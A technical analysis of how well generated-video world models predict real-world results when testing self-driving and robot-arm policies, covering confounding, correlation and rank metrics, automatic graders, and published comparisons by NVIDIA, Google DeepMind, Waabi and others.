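Each sum covers every possible state $w$, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action from outside rather than observing what a driver chose. The sums differ only in the extra $a$ in $p(w \mid H, a)$. In a recording, the driver's action is a clue about the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two predictions agree only if the action provides no information about that state beyond what the history contains.

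Suppose that half of all drivers in the next lane would leave room for a cut-in and half would not, and that human drivers can tell which by checking the mirror. They cut in 90 per cent of the time when the other driver would leave room and 10 per cent when not. In 90 per cent of recorded cut-ins, therefore, the driver behind left room. A model that learned this from forward-facing video would show an unwilling driver after 10 per cent of cut-ins. On real roads, a driving policy that ignored the traffic behind it would meet an unwilling driver in 50 per cent of its cut-ins.

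The simulator would make that careless policy look much safer than it is, but it would be about right for a policy that checks as carefully as human drivers do. Its error therefore depends on which policy is being tested, which also breaks premise 5. Adding rear cameras would help, because the history $H$ would then include what the driver saw in the mirror. Recording more drives from the same forward camera would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

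Timing can cause a similar error. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) points out that a model that receives the ego vehicle's future path can make other drivers respond before the ego vehicle has moved. In a simulator that generates half a second at once, the driver behind could brake up to half a second too early, cutting a one-second reaction time to as little as half a second. Updating all road users' plans more often reduces this error.

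### How developers can check reactions

Developers can never recover a particular missing reaction, but they can learn about average reactions. A large fleet records thousands of cut-ins with different gaps and speeds, some careful and some careless. An analyst could select those with gaps of seven to nine metres, measure how soon the drivers behind braked, and compare the results with generated rollouts from similar starting points. The comparison is fair if the recordings include everything that influenced both the decision to cut in and the reaction. It also needs enough examples. Human drivers rarely make the worst mistakes that a faulty policy might make, so data are scarcest for the policies that most need testing.

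Experiments avoid the problem of hidden influences. On a closed track, a professional driver could cut in at randomly chosen moments, so the timing would not depend on what they saw in the mirror. This would directly measure how the driver behind responds to the cut-in itself. But volunteers on a test track are probably more alert than commuters, and nobody can ethically test how distracted drivers respond to a dangerously small gap at motorway speed. A driving simulator allows more dangerous trials, though people may react differently when they know they cannot be hurt.

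Another approach is to generate several futures from the same start. Seo and colleagues kept the initial image, ego path and road map fixed but changed the random noise. In some of their examples, one rollout ended in a collision and another did not. If a collision has a 10 per cent chance in the model, a single rollout will usually miss it, but 20 rollouts have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one collision.

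Sampling shows the range of reactions the model is likely to generate, but it does not make that range more realistic. In the mirror example, unwilling drivers would still appear in 10 per cent of rollouts even after a million runs. Sampling is therefore most useful after fleet data or experiments have shown that the model's mix of reactions is about right.

### People near robots

Driving datasets show plenty of other road users, but robot datasets mostly show an arm working alone at a table. They include very few examples of how someone responds when a robot reaches for the cup they were about to pick up. They might pull back, grab the cup anyway or push the arm away. There are no lanes or rights of way to make the response more predictable, and people who live with a robot will probably change how they behave around it as they get used to it.

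Even in driving, there is less evidence about people than about vehicles. Zhang and colleagues recorded only ten pedestrian crossings, too few to analyse separately, and the BirdDreams raters judged only vehicles. A box on a map can show where a pedestrian is, but not whether she has seen the car. When software sets the box's path in advance, as in OmniDreams, the video can show a pedestrian hesitating while the box keeps moving into the road.

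Factories mostly avoid predicting what people will do. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors around machinery, uses fixed speeds of 1.6 metres a second for a person walking towards the machine and 2 metres a second for a reaching hand. If a robot needs half a second to detect the hand and stop, it has to start stopping when the hand is a metre away. Testers can apply the same rule to generated video by having a hand enter the scene at that speed from every direction, without modelling why the person reached. The rule doesn't suit a household robot that has to hand things to people, because the robot would stop whenever someone came within a metre.

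## How well generated tests predict real results for robots

Robot arms allow the most direct check on generated tests. A team can run a policy on a real arm, run it again in generated video that starts from the same scene, and compare the success rates. Real trials are slow, but failures such as dropping an object are usually harmless, so robotics researchers have far more real failures to compare with than researchers who study car crashes.

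### Ranking agreement and absolute agreement

Generated tests have *ranking agreement* with real ones if they rank policies in the same order, and *absolute agreement* if they give the same success rates. Ranking agreement is enough for a developer choosing between two policies, but deciding whether a robot may work in a kitchen requires absolute agreement, because even the best of eight policies may fail too often.

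Most studies report the *Pearson correlation*, $r$. Suppose policy $i$ succeeds in a fraction $R_i$ of its real trials and a fraction $G_i$ of its generated ones, and let $\bar R$ and $\bar G$ be the averages over all policies. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(G_i-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the points on a graph of generated against real success rates lie exactly on a straight line. The line can have any upward slope and any intercept.

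The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, looks only at the order. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator put on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. It then averages these differences over all $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(G_i<G_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the simulator misorders the pair and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 means a perfect order. Take four policies and two simulators:

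| Success rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Simulator 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Simulator 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

Simulator 1 has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, the best possible scores. Yet its predicted success rates are 35 percentage points too low on average. A developer who took them literally would think policy D fails 60 per cent of the time, when it really fails 10 per cent.

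Simulator 2 swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.2. Its MMRV is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.1, and its correlation falls to 0.8. If the real success rates of B and C had been 59 and 60 per cent, the same swap would have raised the MMRV to only 0.005, which is sensible because choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. But the MMRV can never exceed the gap between the highest and lowest real success rates. If every policy succeeds between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, even a simulator that orders them at random scores 0.1 or less.

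### Eight policies in Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's robotics team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team varied the positions of the objects, the clutter around them and the backdrop. It also reworded, misspelled and translated the instructions and made them more or less specific, for a total of 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

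Each generated rollout began with the first images from the robot's four cameras and lasted eight seconds. People marked it as a success or failure. The team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including the tests in novel scenes.

In ordinary scenes, the generated tests ranked the eight policies accurately, and generated success rates correlated strongly and linearly with real ones, though the generated rates were lower. The real rates are uncertain too. In 80 trials, a policy that truly succeeds half the time can easily score from 39 to 61 per cent, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes seem to rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

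The harder test used the edited scenes that the team rebuilt on real tables, with coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that soft toys of either size would harm performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Results on the real robots broadly matched this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low.

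That correlation is based on only four kinds of novelty, too few to rule out chance. The videos are more persuasive because they suggest why new objects were so hard for the policy. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy often moved the arm towards the more familiar banana. A developer could use that finding, for example, to collect demonstrations with a wider range of objects. The mistake also happens before the gripper touches anything, so it depends little on the contact physics that video models get wrong.

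The team then compared five policies within each kind of novelty. Generated and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and soft toys. The results give developers the least guidance on unfamiliar objects, where the policies most need improvement, because all five did badly and were hard to tell apart.

All the policies in the study were variants of one model trained on data from the same fleet of robots. They probably respond similarly to flaws in generated video, which makes them easier to rank than unrelated policies.

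### What the highest correlations compare

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested a more varied set of policies, including two fairly small networks, Diffusion Policy and ACT, and two large general-purpose ones, π0 and π0.5. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in the real world and in the simulator. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the simulator does not favour one design over another.

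Wang and colleagues' simulator is also small. It runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. For each real task, they trained it on about 600 episodes of free play with the robot, which took one person around six hours to record. Free play probably includes many of the missed grasps and stray pushes that successful demonstrations lack. But they drew the 20 starting positions from the same range as the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the simulator would work in unfamiliar scenes. They also included partly trained versions of each policy, which spreads out the scores and makes the policies easier to rank.

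*WorldGym*, an earlier simulator, had a similar limit. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, WorldGym gave useful information about how policies rank and how often they succeed, but on tasks like those in its training data.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a world model on scenes that differed more from its training scenes. They trained the model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and compared its results with RoboArena, a benchmark in which different laboratories test policies on the same type of robot. They ran eight policies in the model for a total of 4,186 rollouts, each lasting 30 seconds and beginning with the first images of a real RoboArena trial. This took 100 hours on one data-centre processor. The correlation between the model's results and the RoboArena leaderboard was 0.989.

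That figure uses a score from 0 to 5 for how far the robot got with its task. When Jeon and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the correlation was 0.901. The progress score gives credit for approaching and touching the right object, even if the object then dissolves because the world model has failed. Jeon and colleagues report that most such failures happen during contact, while the scene before contact is usually stable. The higher correlation may therefore be due in large part to the part of the task that the simulator handles best. It also cannot show whether the scores match in absolute terms, because a progress score and a leaderboard score are on different scales.

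Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to look like eight places where real tests are difficult, including a spacecraft, an operating room and a nuclear facility. The correlation was still 0.970, and they suggest that such tests could support safe evaluation before robots work there. But nobody had run the policies in those places, so they compared the results with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The result therefore shows only that the order of the policies held when the scenery in the video changed. The order could still differ in a real spacecraft, where a released cup drifts away instead of staying on the table.

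*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest absolute agreement. Its world model, HF-WM, predicted the success rates of six RoboArena policies with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Each policy was evaluated on the same 90 sessions, for 540 evaluations in all. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. The only ranking error was that HF-WM tied two policies whose real results differed by one success. One success in 90 sessions is a difference of 0.011, which averaged over six policies gives the MMRV of 0.002.

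However, HF-WM generated each video from the first image of the session and the complete sequence of actions that the policy had already chosen, rather than running the policy in a closed loop. The policies never received generated images, so the comparison does not test whether they respond to them as they do to real ones (premise 4).

The recorded actions can also reveal the outcome. A robot that has grasped a cup lifts it and moves towards the shelf, while one that has missed often goes back and tries again. Replaying the actions gives the world model this reaction as input, whereas in a closed loop it has to predict whether the grasp worked before the policy reacts. A developer also could not replay a new policy's actions without first running the policy on a real robot, and by then the real result is known.

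Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, report a correlation of 0.99, but with success rates in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. A physics simulator is a convenient reference because it can repeat exactly the same scene thousands of times. But if LIBERO lets a gripper hold a cup that would slip in reality, a world model scores higher by making the same error. The result shows that PrimeSim can substitute for LIBERO, but whether LIBERO predicts results on real robots needs separate evidence.

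### Why some simulators are too pessimistic and others too optimistic

Veo underestimated real performance, but the simulator built by Wang and colleagues slightly overestimated it on three of its four tasks. Ma and colleagues used tasks such as folding a paper box and pouring out chips to compare their world model, GigaWorld-1, with three entries from a public competition. The competition models often overestimated success rates, while GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real ones.

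Two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. Optimism bias turns some failed grasps into successes, while objects that melt or multiply during contact spoil some grasps that should have worked. Suppose the simulator shows a share $a$ of real failures as successes, and a share $b$ of real successes as failures. A policy with a real success rate $R$ then has a generated success rate of

$$G = (1-b)R + a(1-R)$$

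If $a$ is 10 per cent and $b$ is 30 per cent, a policy that really succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 64 per cent, and one that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 16 per cent. The same simulator understates the strong policy's success rate and overstates the weak one's. It gives the right rate only for a policy that really succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Calling a simulator "optimistic" or "pessimistic" is therefore incomplete without saying how good the tested policies were.

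The formula describes a straight line, so the correlation is still 1. A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could also recover the real rate:

$$R = \frac{G-a}{1-a-b}$$

For the strong policy, this gives (0.64 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.90. The correction works only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every policy, as premise 5 requires.

Even constant error rates make rare failures hard to measure. In the DreamTrue comparison, about 8 per cent of real failures were shown as successes, and about 11 per cent of real successes were shown as failures. At those rates, a policy that really fails 1 per cent of the time would appear to fail 12.3 per cent of the time, and one that really fails 2 per cent of the time would appear to fail 13.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 27,000 generated rollouts of each policy, compared with about 2,300 real trials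 of each. Generated tests may still be cheaper, but most of the failures they show would be false alarms.

### WMBench and the frozen video

A nearly correct success rate can hide wrong verdicts on individual attempts, as with DreamTrue. WMBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, compares rollouts one by one. It contains 2,989 recordings from eight task families. About half show a person controlling the robot, and the rest show both successful and failed attempts by policies. The world model receives the first frame of a recording it has not trained on, runs the policy in a closed loop, and should reach the same outcome as the real robot.

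More than 100 teams entered the competition that used this benchmark. Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 short segments of generated video from their entries and chained them into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments. That makes somewhere between 11,000 and 16,000 complete attempts, so the number of outcomes is much smaller than the headline figure suggests. Three people scored each attempt:

| Score | Outcome matches the real robot's | Quality of the video |
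|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Distorted objects, poor physics or a misplaced arm |
| 1 | No | Stable |
| 0 | No | Badly distorted or nonsensical |

Averaging these scores can mislead a safety tester. A model that always predicts the right outcome, but always in flawed video, averages 2. A model that predicts the right outcome in good video two-thirds of the time, and the wrong outcome in stable video the rest of the time, averages 2.33. The second model ranks higher even though a third of its predictions are wrong.

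The benchmark also shows that two measures are poor substitutes for human scoring. Background consistency compares each frame with the first frame and the one before it, and photometric consistency tracks how stable the texture is, so a frozen video scores well on both. Across the competition entries, they correlated negatively with the human scores, at −0.45 and −0.42 respectively, so selecting a simulator by either measure would tend to favour a worse one.

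If the real robot fails in 40 per cent of the recordings, a frozen video of an untouched banana shows the correct outcome 40 per cent of the time. Outcome accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy a model could achieve by ignoring the policy.

Some of the better measures correct for this. Subject consistency, which tracks whether objects keep their appearance, penalises video with too little motion, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.88. Ma and colleagues used the average of six such measures to compare GigaWorld-1 with other models. The main improvement they report, 14.9 per cent, is in that average, not in how often the generated outcome matches the real one.

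Most of these comparisons involve short tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested a small video model over 40 seconds, giving it a permanent copy of the first frame and a memory of recent, earlier and much earlier events. In the last eight seconds, its Fréchet video distance, where lower is better, was 98, compared with 321 without the memory. A simulator that ranks policies well over Veo's eight seconds could rank them badly on a task that takes a minute, because by then it no longer keeps the objects consistent.

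### How reliable automatic graders are

People can score a few thousand videos, but a developer who wants to test every new version of a policy needs to automate the scoring. Developers usually give a vision-language model the robot's instruction and frames from the rollout, and use it to classify whether the robot did what it was told.

Ma and colleagues trained an automated grader, based on the open model Qwen3-VL, to reproduce the four-level human scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8 per cent of the time and came within one level 99.2 per cent of the time. However, a one-level error can still confuse a wrong outcome (scored 1) with a right one (scored 2).

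The agreement is also easier to achieve if most videos deserve the same score. *Weighted kappa* allows for this by comparing the average squared disagreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The observed disagreement was 0.147 and $\kappa$ was 0.73, so chance alone would have produced a disagreement of about 0.55. On a scale from 0 to 3, such a low figure means the scores were bunched together. Statisticians more often call a kappa of 0.73 "substantial", though Ma and colleagues describe the agreement as near-perfect.

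As in *Principia*, a model without special training was bad at judging physics. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to rate contact, friction and force in the generated videos, and its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the human scores (−0.11).

Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, as the grader without retraining it. In about 100 rollouts that they checked by hand, it gave scores roughly one point higher than people did on the scale from 0 to 5. It sometimes marked a task as completed when the scene had hardly changed. If the grader overscores every policy by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and only the absolute scores are wrong. But a policy that often leaves the objects untouched would gain more from this mistake than one that knocks them over.

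The correlation with real results also depends on the grader and its instructions. Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge success only from the two fixed cameras and to use the camera on the robot's wrist only to look for faults in the video. When they let it use all three views to judge success, the rank correlation with RoboArena fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the ordinary correlation from 0.989 to 0.944. Newer graders may make fewer mistakes, but changing the grader changes the simulator's error rates, so the developer needs to compare the simulator with real trials again.

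A lenient grader can also hide a pessimistic world model. If the model shows failure in one of every ten grasps that would succeed on the real robot, and the grader marks just enough failed grasps as successes to make up for it, the predicted success rate matches the real one. A more accurate grader would then move the predicted rate away from the real one.

### How much six or eight policies can show

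A correlation from a handful of policies is uncertain even if each policy has completed thousands of rollouts. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert $r$ into a quantity that behaves more like an ordinary average:

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For eight policies and a correlation of 0.9, $z$ is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.45. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The lower end would describe a mediocre simulator and the upper end an excellent one. The same calculation for the published results gives:

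| Comparison | Number of points | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, progress score | 8 policies | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld, completed tasks | 8 policies | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| HF-WM, replayed actions | 6 policies | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Veo, novel scenes | 4 kinds of novelty | 0.86 | −0.58 to 0.997 |

The intervals are rough for so few points, and they assume the policies are a random sample of those a developer might test. Policies that share a design or training data are less informative than the same number of unrelated ones. More rollouts make each point more precise but don't add points. This added precision is why the RoboWorld correlation rose with the number of trials.

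The choice of policies matters as much as their number. Suppose real success rates vary across policies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the simulator adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of $e$. The expected correlation is about

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+e^2}}$$

When a simulator's errors are 10 percentage points, its correlation with real results is 0.93 for a mixture of weak and strong policies with $\sigma$ = 25 points. Late in development, when the remaining candidates are all good and $\sigma$ is 5 points, the same simulator's correlation is 0.45. A team that saw the 0.93 figure could easily trust the simulator too much when choosing between two nearly finished policies.

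This uncertainty would shrink quickly if teams pooled their results. With thirty policies, a correlation of 0.9 would have a confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.95. RoboArena already provides shared real results, so teams can evaluate a new world model against them without repeating the trials.

### Task success and harm

All of these correlations concern whether a robot completed its task. Of the studies compared here, only Google DeepMind's tested for harmful behaviour. It staged hazardous scenes in Veo and repeated some of them on a real robot with props. It gave examples of what went wrong but did not compare the rates of harm in generated and real tests.

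A robot can complete its task and still cause harm, for example by pushing one cup off a shelf before putting another on it. It can also fail the task because it rightly stopped for a hand in its way. The RoboWorld scoring scheme gives its lowest score, 0, to any movement unrelated to the instruction, so an arm that drifts harmlessly to one side and an arm that hits a bystander would both score 0. A simulator could rank policies perfectly on such scores and still rank them wrongly for safety.

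Researchers could label the same real and generated rollouts for harm as well as success, counting broken objects, spills and contact with people. Visible harms such as spills would be easy to label, but others would need measurements that video does not contain. For example, a gripper brushing a hand can look much like one crushing it when seen from above the table, and none of these world models predicts the force.

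## How well generated tests predict real results for driving

Driving developers have few real failures to compare with generated ones, but they can use ordinary driving recordings to check premise 4, that a policy responds to generated images as it does to real ones.

### Matched real and generated frames

The check starts with a real clip. A developer gives the world model the clip's first image and the recorded movements of every road user, including the ego vehicle, and generates a second version of the drive. Both versions should show the same scene from the same place at each moment. The developer then runs the same network on both and compares the outputs, which are the positions of vehicles and lane lines for a detector, or the planned paths for a policy.

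Let $o_{\le t}$ be the real frames up to time $t$, $\hat o_{\le t}$ the generated ones, and $\pi(\cdot)_k$ the position that the policy plans for the $k$-th of $K$ future moments. The average gap between the two plans is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \pi(o_{\le t})_k - \pi(\hat o_{\le t})_k\rVert$$

This number should be compared with a baseline, because some policies sample their plans at random, so two runs on the same real frames differ a little. If those runs differ by 20 centimetres and runs on the real and generated versions differ by 25, the generator adds very little difference.

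A consistent gap in one direction between generated and real results is worse than a random one. Suppose a policy always detects pedestrians 0.2 seconds later in generated video than in real video. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.8 metres before it brakes, so the generated tests are harder than real driving. If the policy detected pedestrians earlier because the generator gave them unusually crisp outlines, the tests would be too easy.

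The gap between generated and real video also depends on which part of the clip is measured. A generated clip begins with a real image, so its first frames are bound to look realistic. The Fréchet video distance of OmniDreams nearly triples over a 20-second rollout, so an average over the whole clip could greatly understate the gap at the end.

Small differences in single frames may also be a poor guide to how the car ends up driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors measured on recorded frames correlate poorly with results in closed-loop simulation, even more poorly than earlier work had suggested. It explains that policies do worst in rare or difficult moments, which have little effect on an ordinary average. Giving more weight to moments when the policy was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 per cent in CARLA. The paper compared policies with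 recorded driving, not real images with generated ones, but the same weighting would suit a matched-frame test, because a gap of half a metre matters more when a child is at the kerb than on an empty road.

### Detector and lane scores for OmniDreams

NVIDIA did part of this check. It generated 1,000 clips from drives that it had kept out of the training data, then ran two existing networks on the results, BEVFormer for vehicles and LATR for lane lines. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives these scores for the one-camera version:

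| | Slow original | Final model | Final model, fast decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, lenient about distance | 0.378 | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| Vehicle detection, distance errors penalised | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| Lane-line detection (F1) | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| Sideways error of distant lane lines (lower is better) | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.352 |
| Correct type of lane line | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.2% |

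The generator reproduces lane lines well. Vehicle detection is weaker, and its score falls by more than a third when the metric penalises errors in distance, which matter because a driving policy relies on distance to brake. But camera-only detectors often misjudge distance in real images too, so the generator may not be the cause.

BEVFormer's score on the real clips would settle that, but NVIDIA's tables do not include it. A simulator should match the real score rather than beat it, so without that score it is unknown whether the generated vehicles are too easy or too hard to detect. If BEVFormer scored 0.45 on the real clips, the generated vehicles would be too hard. If it scored 0.38, the final model's vehicles would be slightly too easy, and the fast decoder would be closer to reality for this detector, even though its video is much less realistic by the Fréchet measure.

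NVIDIA has the real footage of all 1,000 drives, so it could produce the missing figures with little effort. The original recordings have 1,080 lines, while OmniDreams generates 704 lines and sends its frames to AlpaSim as JPEG images. Shrinking and compressing the real clips in the same way would show how much of any gap comes from resolution and compression, which engineers can easily change.

A good detector score would not fully establish premise 4, because BEVFormer detects vehicles, while a policy that maps images directly to a path may also rely on brake lights, a pedestrian's posture or the sheen of a wet road.

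### The comparison with NuRec

NVIDIA also tested whole policies in a closed loop in AlpaSim, first with images from OmniDreams and then with images from NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator. The traffic, physics and starting state of each scene stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the images.

The test used 501 recorded scenes, each with a rollout of 20 seconds, and four policies:

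- a policy that NVIDIA built from OmniDreams
- Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras
- Alpamayo 1.5 with two cameras, both facing forward
- Alpamayo 1.5 with one forward camera

NVIDIA counted collisions and departures from the road. Ranking the policies by total incidents gives the order listed, from best to worst, in both simulators. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world for closed-loop policy evaluation".

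Near the path of the recording car, NuRec's images closely resemble the original footage, so NVIDIA treats its results as a strong guide to what each policy would do in reality. The policies rank in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec, so NVIDIA treats OmniDreams as a good guide too.

The first step is reasonable for the images but not for the outcomes, because none of the four policies drove a real car in this comparison. Both sets of results came from AlpaSim, with the same simulated traffic and brakes. If those brakes were too strong, the same collisions would be missing from both sets of results, which would still agree.

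Some of the incidents may also have had little to do with the images. When NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 1.5 separately in NuRec, most of its collisions were at the rear. The policy has no rear-facing camera, so the images could affect these collisions only indirectly, for instance by making the policy slow down. If rear collisions were as common in the four-policy test, much of the agreement came from the shared traffic.

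### Incidents beyond four metres

NVIDIA counted an incident only if the ego vehicle was within 4 metres of the recorded path, roughly the width of one lane. This limits the test to the area where NuRec's images are reliable, but it also excludes incidents that happen when the policy has strayed further and is likely to be driving dangerously.

Suppose policy A has an incident in 8 per cent of scenes, half of them more than 4 metres from the recorded path, while policy B has one in 6 per cent, all within 4 metres. Under the rule, A scores 4 per cent and B scores 6 per cent. Both simulators would agree that A is safer, although it has more incidents.

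### How much four policies can show

If the results in OmniDreams were unrelated to those in NuRec, four policies would fall into the same order by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4 per cent of the time. But three of these policies are the same model with four, two and one cameras, and almost any simulator with informative images should rank them in that order. Only the fourth policy's place is uncertain. It has four possible places, so a simulator could put it in the right one by chance 1 time in 4.

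The order of the camera setups is weak evidence that the side views in OmniDreams are consistent enough with the front view to be useful. If the side views had contradicted the front view, adding cameras might have made Alpamayo drive worse, but the extra cameras did not upset the order.

Two simulators can give similar incident totals for a driving policy but differ widely on the types of incident. In one, the policy might hit the car in front in five scenes and leave the road in two, while in the other the numbers are reversed. An engineer relying on the wrong simulator could then fix the wrong fault. NVIDIA breaks its results down by type of incident, but bases its conclusion on the ranking by total incidents.

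The scenes themselves are more revealing still. Suppose a policy has incidents in 35 of the 501 scenes in each simulator. If the two sets of incidents were unrelated, about two scenes would appear in both:

$$\frac{35 \times 35}{501} \approx 2.4$$

The incident rate is 7 per cent either way, but an overlap of 30 would be good evidence that the policy responds to both kinds of image in the same way, while an overlap of three would be a reason to distrust at least one simulator. NVIDIA could calculate the overlap from rollouts it already has, and developers would learn far more from it than from the order of four policies.

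The experiment shows that a few related policies ranked in the same order when generated images replaced reconstructed ones, close to a recorded path. It is a sensible first test of premise 4, but it does not compare the results with real driving.

### Far from the recorded path

The strongest evidence for OmniDreams comes from outside the 4-metre limit. NVIDIA saved the paths that policies drove in OmniDreams and NuRec, then replayed every path in both simulators. It grouped the clips by their average distance from the recorded path and measured each group's Fréchet distance from real video. Close to the recorded path, the two simulators were about equal. Further away, NuRec's images deteriorated quickly, while those from OmniDreams changed much less.

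This is an advantage for premise 4. A policy may brake or swerve because of a smear in a reconstructed image, and that failure doesn't show how it would drive on a real road.

But a low Fréchet distance does not mean that a camera in that position would have seen what the clip shows. For example, a parked van may have blocked the recording car's view of a cyclist coming out of a driveway. The policy then steers three metres to the left in simulation, where a real camera would have seen the cyclist. NuRec shows a smear because it has no footage of the driveway, while OmniDreams fills the gap with a clear image of a hedge. The cyclist was never in the recording, so the map has no box for one either.

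A wrongly generated hedge scores better than a smear because real streets have hedges, but it may be the worse error for a safety test. A tester who sees a smear can throw out the rollout, but has no reason to question a hedge, so a driving policy that speeds up beside it passes the test.

Developers could measure the correctness of generated video without needing any crashes. Two cars could drive the same street a minute apart in different lanes. The world model would start from the first car's footage and generate the view along the second car's path, and developers would compare the result with the second car's real footage. Moving traffic would differ between the drives, but buildings, kerbs and parked vans should match.

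NVIDIA has also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images, using pairs of flawed and clean images. This version starts from the flawed rendering instead of pure noise. Its output keeps the measured layout wherever the recording supplies one, but the model still has to invent content for areas the recording missed.

### Driving the same scenario twice

A more direct test is to run the driving software through a scenario on a real road or track, then through a simulated copy, and compare the two drives. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, has done this with its simulator, Waabi World.

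The usual alternative is to compare overall statistics, such as how often a vehicle brakes hard in simulation and in reality. Waabi argues that this is too weak, because the statistics can match even if the hard braking happens in entirely different places. A simulator with that mismatch cannot be used to find which situations a particular system handles badly.

The company reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). How useful that figure is depends on what the score measures. Suppose it were 100 per cent minus the average position error as a share of the distance travelled. A truck covers 278 metres in ten seconds at 100 km/h, so an error of 0.3 per cent would be 83 centimetres. That would be trivial on an open motorway but could mean a collision beside a stopped car. This score, too, needs a baseline,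 because two real runs never match exactly and even a crude simulator would come close on an empty straight road.

Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, raised a similar objection in Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. He called a 99.7 per cent match a strong result but added that "without technical details, its significance is unclear".

Waabi World's score is also for a reconstruction-based simulator, since Waabi describes rebuilding the shape, appearance and materials of real objects from camera and lidar data. The result shows that paired testing is practical, but it does not apply to a video model that invents the scene.

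Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* describes another method that could help with validation. A real truck drives on a track while a computer adds virtual hazards to its camera and lidar data. The onboard software uses the altered data to control the truck, so real tyres and brakes determine where it stops. This removes errors from simulating the braking, but the test still depends on the software responding to the added hazard as it would to a real one.

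Engineers could also test that on a track. They could have a soft dummy step out in front of the truck, repeat the run with a virtual pedestrian in the same place, and compare when the truck starts to brake. The same comparison would work for a fully generated video of the track.

### What Wayve and Waymo have published

Wayve says that results from early studies of GAIA-3 closely matched real driving results. The report by James gives no figure for the match and does not specify what the studies compared, which could have been average speeds, the ranking of several policies, or the outcomes of individual drives. Shotton's objection to Waabi's score applies at least as strongly here, since Waabi did publish a number.

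GAIA-3 is well suited to a paired test because World-on-Rails changes only the ego vehicle's path. Wayve could take a drive that a policy had completed on the road, restart the same policy from the beginning of that drive in simulation, and check whether it drives the same way. The results would not automatically apply to GAIA-4, whose reactive road users would need a separate check.

Waymo (2021) wanted SimulationCity, a simulator that preceded its generative Waymo World Model, to be "statistically representative of the real world", both in what the sensors record and in how other road users react. The company told Axios that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date" for the World Model. Its announcement of the model did not include those benchmarks or any independent validation data, as Martechvibe's *Waymo Expands Autonomous Testing With AI* points out.

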